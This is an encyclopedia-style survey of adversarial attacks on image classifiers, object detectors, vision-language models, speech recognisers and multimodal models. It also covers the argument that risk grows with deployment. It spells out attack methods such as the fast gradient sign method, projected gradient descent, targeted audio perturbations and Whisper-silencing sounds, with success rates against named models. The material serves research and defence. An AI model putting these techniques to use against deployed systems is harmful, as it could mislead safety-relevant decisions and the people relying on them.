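# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning systems and whether the risk grows with deployment

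## How an input can be crafted to fool a classifier

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of it concerns inputs that someone has built or altered to make a model get them wrong, which researchers usually call "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a perturbation, which is a set of small, carefully computed changes to the pixels. The network gives the altered photograph the wrong label, although the two versions look identical to a person.

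Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, class crafting an input to fool a classifier as "evasion", the term computer security specialists use. Evasion happens after training, when the model is in use. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and from model extraction, in which the attacker queries the model to copy it.

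### Early history

The first targets were spam filters. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), starts with work from 2004 by Dalvi and colleagues and then by Lowd and Meek. The filters they studied added up a weight for every word in an email, and a spammer could get past by misspelling a few "bad" words or adding some "good" ones, starting with the words that carried the largest weights. Many researchers hoped that more complicated, non-linear classifiers would resist such attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own non-linear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive method got only 0.025% of the files past it. Biggio's group suspected that this was because the attack was weak. They built one that followed the classifier's gradient (explained below), and it evaded non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba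 and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep networks while studying what such networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected visible changes to the object or its background. The name "adversarial examples" comes from their paper. Interest grew quickly after that, and Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

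### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these in a series of layers, using a large set of stored numbers called weights or parameters, and produces one score for each possible label. A final formula converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, commonly read as the model's confidence. The classifier returns the label with the highest value. The inputs at which the answer switches from one label to another form the decision boundary.

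Training means finding good weights, which requires a measure of error called the loss. It is usually written L(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x is the input and y is the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 when that confidence is 95%, and about 3 when it is 5%.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises or falls when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In training, these numbers are the weights. The computer calculates the gradient, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

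An attacker uses the same calculus on the other argument of the function. The weights now stay fixed and the pixels change. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each of the 150,528 values, the direction in which a small change makes the loss go up. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the gradients for training, supplies this one too, and cheaply. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the two activities as a single problem:

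min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The part in square brackets is the attack, in which the attacker chooses the allowed δ that increases the loss most. The outer part is adversarial training, which finds weights that keep this loss low. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum and minimises the loss on unaltered examples.

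### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attack result means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, such as "yield sign" for an image of a stop sign. Targeted attacks are generally harder.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker does not know them and can at best send inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Defenders use white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, anyone who attacks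 an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training images showed animals.

A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), usually limits what the attacker can change. It is the largest change permitted under a chosen measure of size, called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ℓ∞ = 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. ℓ0 counts how many values have changed, regardless of the size of each change.

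These norms stand in for a requirement that is harder to define, that the correct answer should stay the same. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out that painting a yield symbol over a stop sign does not fool the classifier, which ought to report a yield sign. A small ℓ∞ budget rules out such changes, but it also rules out many that would not mislead a person. Mądry and colleagues, who use this budget, say that better measures of visual similarity are an important matter for later research. Outside vision, the constraint can be quite different. A malicious program must still run and do its harm after the attacker alters it, however many bytes change.

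An adversarial input does not have to be subtle. Biggio and Roli regard the belief that it must be minimally altered as the main misconception about evasion attacks. Searching for the smallest change suits research into how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who can make larger changes will do so, and will push for a wrong answer with high confidence. One example is the adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern that fools a model when it appears anywhere in the camera's view. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, credit the idea to Brown and colleagues. The threat model restricts the area the patch covers, but the attacker may choose any colours within it.

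### From the gradient to an attack

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, adjusting the weighting until they had about the smallest change that still worked. They made AlexNet, an image classifier, label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps out of 255.

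That procedure has to solve a new optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In words, the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss for the correct label y.
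2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every input value.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope: +1 where a higher value would raise the loss, −1 where a lower value would.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.

The third step discards the information about which pixels matter most, but an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss is close to linear over such a short distance, the best plan is to change every value by the full amount allowed, even where the slope is slight. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

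Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The maxout networks in the table are a type of neural network.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
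| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network for MNIST had an error rate of about 1% on unaltered digits. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, so these perturbations are visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily. Much smaller perturbations can work on ordinary photographs. The same paper shows a picture that GoogLeNet, a large image network, labels differently after a perturbation of ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

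The one-step attack does not always succeed. For ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of around 63–69% under this attack, for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. The sixteenfold increase in the budget made very little difference. This is roughly what one would expect, because the attack measures the slope at one point and extrapolates, and the slope may be quite different further out.

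The remedy is to take several smaller steps and measure the slope again after each. This is projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps. The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget around it. At each step, the computer finds the gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every value by the step size α, which is normally smaller than ε. If the image now lies outside the budget, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means that any value more than ε away from its original moves back to exactly ε away. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, and can restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

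There is no proof that the attack finds the worst perturbation in the set. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and a climb from one starting point may not reach the highest one. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results are good evidence about gradient attacks on those networks, but Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, still lists the lack of a guarantee as a basic difficulty and notes that the strongest attacks depend on restarts and other rules of thumb.

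### Why many tiny changes can add up

A linear model helps explain how changes of one brightness step could overturn a confident answer. Suppose a classifier has two labels and computes a single score s by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. Its confidence in the first label is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a confidence of 95% corresponds to a score of about 2.94.

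Suppose the model has 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 1/255, one brightness step. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 together lower it by about 5.9. The score drops from 2.94 to −2.96, and the confidence from 95% to about 5%.

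If the changes have the same size but random signs, about half push the score up and half push it down, so they largely cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 here, and the score shifts by about 0.015, which keeps the confidence within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. A camera sensor can therefore add noise of this size to every picture without anyone noticing a fault in the model.

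Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs, whose weights have average magnitude m, and a limit of ε on the change to each input. Changing every input by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel changes by more than ε, provided that the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this perturbation, which is the worst one within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on attacked ones.

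Experiments on neural networks also show that aligned changes reduce accuracy far more than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Training on noisy digits gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks that way, and the one-step attack still caused error rates of 86% and 90%.

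Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nearly so over short distances, because designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways and so are easier to train. On this account, a deep network is vulnerable for the same reason as the two-label model above. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation but proposed a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of near-linearity directly. If it were right, an image and its attacked version should lie within the same linear region of the network. They did not, and the network was markedly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

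The one-step attack can succeed even when a model's function curves considerably, because it only requires the slope at the starting point to indicate a harmful direction. Therefore, neither its success nor the worked example, which shows how small changes can accumulate, proves that deep networks fail because of linearity. Other explanations focus on the data and the features that a model learns from it.

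### Attacks without the parameters

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's gradient, but often does not need it, because an input built to fool one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting inputs to the target. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a variant that requires hardly any data of the attacker's own when the target answers queries over the internet. The attacker sends the target artificial inputs, records the labels it returns, and trains the substitute on those labeled inputs.

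Adversarial inputs built against one model can also fool another, which is called transfer, but the success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one small neural network, and a slightly larger one misclassified 6.6% of them. It made no errors on digits altered with larger random noise. Digits built against a heavily constrained linear classifier fooled the other models between 34% and 76% of the time, though their perturbations were also more than twice as large. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report transfer rates from under 1% to 100% among five kinds of model on MNIST, depending on which kind the attacker used as the substitute and which was the target.

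An attacker can also craft an input by querying the target. If the target returns its confidence values, the attacker can make small changes to the input, see how the values change, and estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and work along the decision boundary towards the original picture. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

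### Measuring resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget, so it depends on which attacks are tried. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and measured 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacker and 64% against black-box transfer attacks. Testing only with the transfer attacks would have made the model seem considerably safer than it was.

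Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack could always lower it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that a test that finds n harmful inputs shows that at least n exist, whereas security requires some assurance that at most n exist. Certified robustness provides a limited form of this assurance by mathematically guaranteeing that no perturbation within a stated size changes the label of a given input.

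Testing a classifier at only one limit on perturbation size can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the limit rises, because a classifier that is more accurate on clean inputs may lose accuracy faster under attack. In their example from a humanoid robot's vision system, a defence that rejected inputs unlike the training data worked against small perturbations but failed against larger ones, even though the attacked pictures still looked nothing like the objects the system reported.

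All these figures describe a model on its own, but a product usually contains more than a model. In Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot's driving example, a camera takes a picture, software prepares it, the classifier labels the sign, and further software determines whether the car brakes. The attack surface is every point at which an outsider can feed input to such a system or otherwise influence it. The classifier may well mislabel a perturbed stop sign without making the car drive on, for instance if the car also has a map of known stop signs. An attack succeeds at the system level only if it changes what the whole product does.

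## The same weakness in image, speech and multimodal models

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers. Researchers have also fooled object detectors, speech recognisers, and models that combine images, sound and text. People disagree about how dangerous this is in practice, but they accept that an attacker with enough access can fool an undefended model of any of these kinds in a laboratory. The attacks differ in what the attacker alters, how large the change may be, and whether a person would notice it.

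### Classifiers and object detectors

The panda photograph from the previous section shows how large the effect on a classifier can be. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces the original figures. The network was 57.7% confident that the unaltered picture showed a panda and 99.3% confident that the altered one showed a gibbon.

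An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, so an attacker can try to make an object disappear as well as change its label. Many recent detectors are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Older attacks, designed for convolutional detectors, transfer poorly to transformers. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts attention directly, using a small perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit. Perturbations built on either of two transformer detectors, DETR-R50 and DINO-R50, also worked on the other.

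An attacker who can alter only part of the scene can use an adversarial patch. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), the attacker sees the detector's confidence scores but not its parameters. A patch 60 pixels across changed the top label on one picture from "boat" (score 0.91) to "cat" (0.92). A person would notice the patch but still recognize the boat. The patches had a strong effect on convolutional detectors and a somewhat weaker one on a transformer.

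### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. Its vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent what the picture contains. Another component converts the embeddings into a form that a language model can process together with the question. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary.

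The attack from the previous section works almost unchanged on vision language models. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates it on PaliGemma 2, an open model, with a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?" The attacker has the model's parameters but can change only the picture. The attack uses projected gradient descent to reduce the loss, which is the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After four steps, "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" scored higher, and after twenty the scores were 13.7 for "go" and 5.6 for "stop", making "go" more than 3,000 times as likely.

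An attacker can also target answers that the designer did not have in mind. When NVIDIA targeted "eject" instead, the model answered "eject". NVIDIA points out that the model is in effect a classifier with as many classes as there are tokens. Software designed for "stop" or "go" may have no rule for other answers.

For a whole sentence, the attacker needs a loss that covers every token. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the one that developers use in training:

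L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p)

Here x is the picture, p is the question or instruction, and yₜ is token number t of the answer. Each term is larger when the model assigns that token a lower probability, given x, p and the earlier tokens. As with a classifier, the attacker either raises this loss for the correct answer or lowers it for a chosen sentence.

Computing that gradient through an entire model takes a lot of memory. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the vision encoder, which made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. For a targeted attack, they chose a target picture, such as one of an ambulance, and adjusted the original picture, such as one of a tank, until its embedding was as close as possible to the target's, with a limit on the change to each colour value.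 For an untargeted attack, they moved the picture's embedding as far as possible from its original position. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not the language model's.

They ran this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each paired at random with a target picture. A separate language model judged whether the resulting descriptions matched. The table gives the results for the smallest budget they tried, ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255.

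| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Making a model misdescribe an image is much easier than making it produce a chosen description. An untargeted attack can succeed with almost any movement away from the original embedding, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a particular embedding, which random pairing often put far away. Quadrupling the perturbation budget raised the targeted rate for Qwen to 25% but left Phi's unchanged. Phi may be harder to steer, or this attack may suit it badly. The untargeted figures also depend on the judge, because a judge that counted small wording differences as changes in meaning would inflate them. The paper describes the altered tank picture as visually indistinguishable from the original,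 although the smallest budget tested is larger than the 8/255 common in this research.

Fox and colleagues found much smaller effects. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision using projected gradient descent with full access to the models, and tested each on 500 questions about pictures. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% at a budget of 8/255, and Llama's fell from 42.8% to 33.0%. Llama's accuracy before the attack was far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports, probably because of how the experiment formatted its inputs.

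This attack appears to have been weak. Llama answered 32.4% of questions correctly at a budget of 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that found the worst change would do at least as much damage at the larger budget. Sampling error of three or four points may explain part of the gap. At the maximum budget the attacker could replace the picture with any other, and LLaVA still got 51.4% right. Many of the questions must have been answerable without the picture, or the scoring must have been lenient. Malik and colleagues attacked a smaller version of LLaVA with stronger methods, including combinations of several attacks, and its performance without a defence fell to nearly zero. The contrast suggests that testing with a weak attack can make a model look much more resistant than it is.

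Other attacks limit how much of the picture they change. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked captioning models that divide a picture into 577 small squares. Altering seven of them, about 1.2% of the picture, produced captions of the attacker's choice 94–96% of the time. The attack is universal, meaning the attacker does not have to compute a new change for each picture.

Some attacks work without the target's parameters. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports targeted attacks on captions from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and from five commercial models in OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, whose parameters are private. Success rates ranged from about 50% to 68%. The same paper's untargeted attacks on captions in two standard datasets succeeded only about 19% of the time, so the success rate in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

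### Why a transcript is harder to control

The input to a speech recogniser is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the movement of the air. Mozilla's open-source recogniser DeepSpeech takes in 16,000 of these numbers per second. The attacker adds a second, quieter waveform, usually limiting its loudness relative to the speech, measured in decibels.

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a transcript can be any string of characters. Small errors in a transcript are easy to cause but rarely useful to an attacker. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a recogniser that writes "sentense" for "sentence". An attacker would usually want a particular phrase and would have to get every character of it right.

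Timing also makes speech models harder to attack. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it assigns a probability to every letter, to a space, and to a blank symbol that means "no new letter here". Software then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so that "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many sequences of symbols therefore produce the same phrase, and the attacker does not know in advance which frame should carry which letter. An earlier attack, Houdini, could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar.

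Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by using the loss that trains such recognisers, called connectionist temporal classification. It adds up the probability of every possible alignment, meaning every sequence of frames that reduces to the phrase:

P(phrase) = Σ over alignments π of [ Π over frames i of P(frame i carries symbol πᵢ) ]

The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. There are exponentially many alignments, but a standard algorithm computes the sum efficiently. The attack then goes as follows:

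1. Choose a recording, a target phrase and a generous limit on loudness.
2. Search for an added waveform that minimises its own squared size plus a weighted copy of the loss for the target phrase. The gradient passes back through the recogniser and through the step that turns the waveform into frequencies.
3. When the transcript matches the target exactly, lower the loudness limit and continue from there.
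4. Stop when no solution can be found under the limit.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to make a speech recognizer transcribe each one as ten different wrong phrases, chosen at random. Every attempt succeeded. The average perturbation was 31 decibels below the speech, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

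If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the "X" has to change, but the method can still lower its loss by making the "A" more certain. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, a plain-language account from 2018, gives this as the reason the first version added more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage that keeps the alignment found in the first, stops raising a letter's probability once it is the most likely one in its frame, and gives difficult letters more weight. This reduced the average distortion to 38 decibels below the speech. These quieter versions work reliably only when the recogniser takes the most likely symbol in each frame, but DeepSpeech can also use a more thorough search.

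Some outputs required more distortion than others. Each extra character in the target transcription added about 0.1 decibels. Making five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech took a perturbation that was, on average, 20 decibels quieter than the music. Silence was the easiest target, since a perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech could make any phrase transcribe as nothing.

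The experiments also bear on the idea that near-linearity explains adversarial inputs. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly but could not make it produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first in the direction of the step, then levelled off well before the transcript matched the chosen phrase. Producing that phrase took many steps, along a path that was not apparent from the slope at the starting point.

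These attacks assumed full access to DeepSpeech and a sound file fed straight into it. A small amount of random noise could undo the basic attack. A version that survived such noise had to be about 10 decibels louder, and one that survived MP3 compression about 15. None of the attacks worked when played through a speaker and recorded again, a problem that later attacks have partly overcome.

### Hiding the change from a listener

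Decibels are a poor guide to what people hear. A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in pitch and occur at about the same time, an effect called masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard detail that listeners would not hear. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, point out that a perturbation that is large by the usual norms may therefore be inaudible, while a small one may be easy to hear. They trace the use of masking in attacks to 2019 papers by Qin and colleagues, Schönherr and colleagues, and Szurley and Kolter.

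An attacker who uses masking first analyses the original recording and estimates, for each moment and frequency band, how loud an added sound could be before a listener noticed it. The attacker then searches for a perturbation, penalising any sound above that threshold. The added sound ends up mainly under the loud parts of the speech, at nearby frequencies, with little in the pauses. The total change can be larger than a plain loudness limit would allow, because the speech covers most of it.

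Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, hide the change differently. They convert the speech into features that describe its sounds at a higher level than the raw waveform, and change those features by at most 10% of their overall size. A vocoder, a program that generates speech from such features, then turns them back into audio. The change is now part of how the voice sounds rather than a separate layer of noise.

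Ten volunteers compared 100 pairs of original and altered clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. Volunteers who transcribed the altered clips got 5.47% of the words wrong. Whisper-small, an OpenAI recogniser with public parameters, had a word error rate of 75.4% on the altered speech and 4.75% on the original. This rate counts the words the recogniser replaced, left out or inserted, as a share of the words actually spoken. When the experimenters removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the error rate was only 6.6%, so the vocoder caused few of the errors. Unlike the attack on DeepSpeech, this one is untargeted.

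### Attacks on live speech and silencing

The Gradient noted in 2018 that an attacker had to tailor the perturbation to each recording and could not do so in real time. Xie and colleagues built an attack that targets speech as it is being spoken. It transcribes the first second or more and uses a language model to predict the next words. A generator then uses the sound and the predicted text to produce three seconds of interference. They trained the generator with full access to the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0. The added sound had at most one hundredth of the energy of the speech, and white noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

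The attack raised the word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%, assuming no delay between listening and attacking. But generating the interference took 0.6 seconds on average. With a delay of half a second or a second, error rates were between 11% and 21%, which is a fairer estimate of what the attack could do to live speech. Xie and colleagues did not test whether listeners would notice the interference.

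Making a speech recogniser return an empty transcript is much easier. Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-text marker. An attacker therefore only needs to make that marker the first token, however long the recording is. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained a single sound of about 0.64 seconds to do this when placed before any English recording. They had full access to the two small versions of Whisper they attacked, and the sound produced empty transcripts 93% and 94% of the time. A quieter sound than earlier work had recommended was enough.

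### Transfer between speech recognisers

These three studies also tested their attacks on recognisers other than the one used to build them. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned mainly from unlabelled speech and, like DeepSpeech, assign symbols frame by frame. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio and generates text token by token.

| Attack | Built on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
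| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-small | 75.4% word error rate |
| | | Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| | | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| | | HuBERT | 39.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 35.6% |
| | | HuBERT | 19.1% |
| | | Whisper-small | within about 1.5 points of the normal 4% |
| Wong and Shen | Whisper small.en | Whisper small.en | 94.8% empty transcripts |
| | | Whisper tiny.en | 0% empty transcripts |

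Xie and colleagues conclude that attacks do not transfer between the two types of recogniser. They suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch of sound. Liao and colleagues did transfer an attack, in the opposite direction, and two differences in method could explain this. Their attack changes features that many recognisers share, while Xie and colleagues change the raw waveform. It also alters the whole recording, which leaves less undamaged speech to correct from. The limit that Xie and colleagues found therefore seems specific to one family of attacks, and it would be unsafe to treat it as a property of Whisper.

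Attacks do not always transfer within a family of models either, as Wong and Shen's sound shows. Sharing learned parameters seems to matter more, and the two sizes of Whisper have separate parameters despite their similar designs. Companies often fine-tune a public recogniser, training it a little further on their own recordings. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested attacks built on a public model against private, fine-tuned versions of it, and found them almost as effective as attacks made with the private models' own parameters.

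### Sound combined with video and text

A model that takes in several kinds of input could in principle use one to check another. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attacking only the soundtrack of video clips. Its main target, VideoLLaMA2, answers written questions about such clips. The model answered 95.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the original soundtrack, but only 3.9% with added sound and the same pictures and questions. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the added sound did more than mask useful information.

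The attacker had full access and trained one ten-second sound that repeats for the length of the clip, so the same sound works on many clips. In the attack that cut accuracy to 3.9%, the added sound carried about four times the energy of the original soundtrack. Other versions were quieter, but the added sound was still nearly as strong as the original. One of these quieter versions overturned 56% of the answers that had been correct.

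The content of the added sound clearly matters, not just its loudness. Another version of the attack added sound with about fourteen times the energy of the original but overturned only 10% of correct answers. The setting also matters, since the sound that did the most damage on general clips overturned just 13.8% of correct answers about musical performances. The attack transferred poorly to two other models, with success rates of 4.6% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. However, Hussain and colleagues tested transfer with the version that overturned only 10% on VideoLLaMA2 itself, so a stronger attack might transfer better.

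### A common route, with different requirements

In most of these systems, the attack does its damage in the encoder, before the model starts to compose an answer. Zini and colleagues needed to attack only the encoder. Hussain and colleagues tried six attacks on VideoLLaMA2. The one that disrupted the output of its audio encoder overturned 89% of correct answers, while the other five overturned between 10% and 56%. Malik and colleagues optimised their perturbations through both the vision encoder and the language model, but found that the harm came mainly through the encoder.

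This helps explain why a better language model may not solve the problem, since it works from embeddings that are already wrong. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues in which neither a larger language model nor sharper images made vision-language models more resistant. Whisper's success against the live attack suggests that context can help when part of the input is undamaged. VideoLLaMA2's confidence gave little warning of an attack, averaging 0.85 under the strongest attack and 0.93 on unaltered clips.

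The attacks require very different levels of access to the target. Those that control the exact output, such as a phrase from DeepSpeech or "go" from PaliGemma 2, used the target's own parameters. Without them, success rates range from roughly two thirds for some captions from commercial models to zero for attacks transferred between two sizes of Whisper. An attacker can sometimes get around this lack of access if the target contains a public encoder, because the attacker can inspect that part even when the rest of the system is secret.

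## The view that exposure grows with each deployment

People disagree about what these laboratory results mean for deployed models. One view is that the danger grows with use, because each new system gives attackers another target, another way in or a bigger reward. Nicholas Carlini, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, held this view in 2016. Communications of the ACM's *Learning Securely* quotes him as not wanting to wait "until machine learning algorithms are being used on billions of devices" and only then see attacks. He feared that the field would repeat software developers' habit of adding security after building the product.

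Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot reasoned the same way two years later. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, they wrote that protections become "increasingly important" as machine learning spreads to settings where somebody has an incentive to interfere with it. Their examples included automated trading, driverless vehicles and malware detection.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they expected machine learning, like any computer technology deployed at scale, to "face motivated adversaries". Eniolade (2026) applies the argument to medicine in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, writing that hospitals deploy prediction models without formal adversarial testing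 and that a model affecting millions of patients a year is an attractive target.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The flaw is general. An attacker with enough access can fool an undefended model of any common kind.
2. Nobody has a full repair.
3. Each deployment adds opportunity or reward for an attacker.

If all three hold, exposure grows with deployment unless defences improve fast enough to make up for it. Exposure here means the opportunity for a successful attack, whether or not anyone takes it.

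The experiments in the previous section support the first premise, although their success rates varied widely. On the second premise, *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, describes progress as slow even on "toy" problems such as resisting small perturbations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can both consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. This evidence is indirect, because those safeguards cover much more than altered pictures and sounds. Partial repairs also matter to the argument, since a lower success rate can offset some growth in the number of systems.

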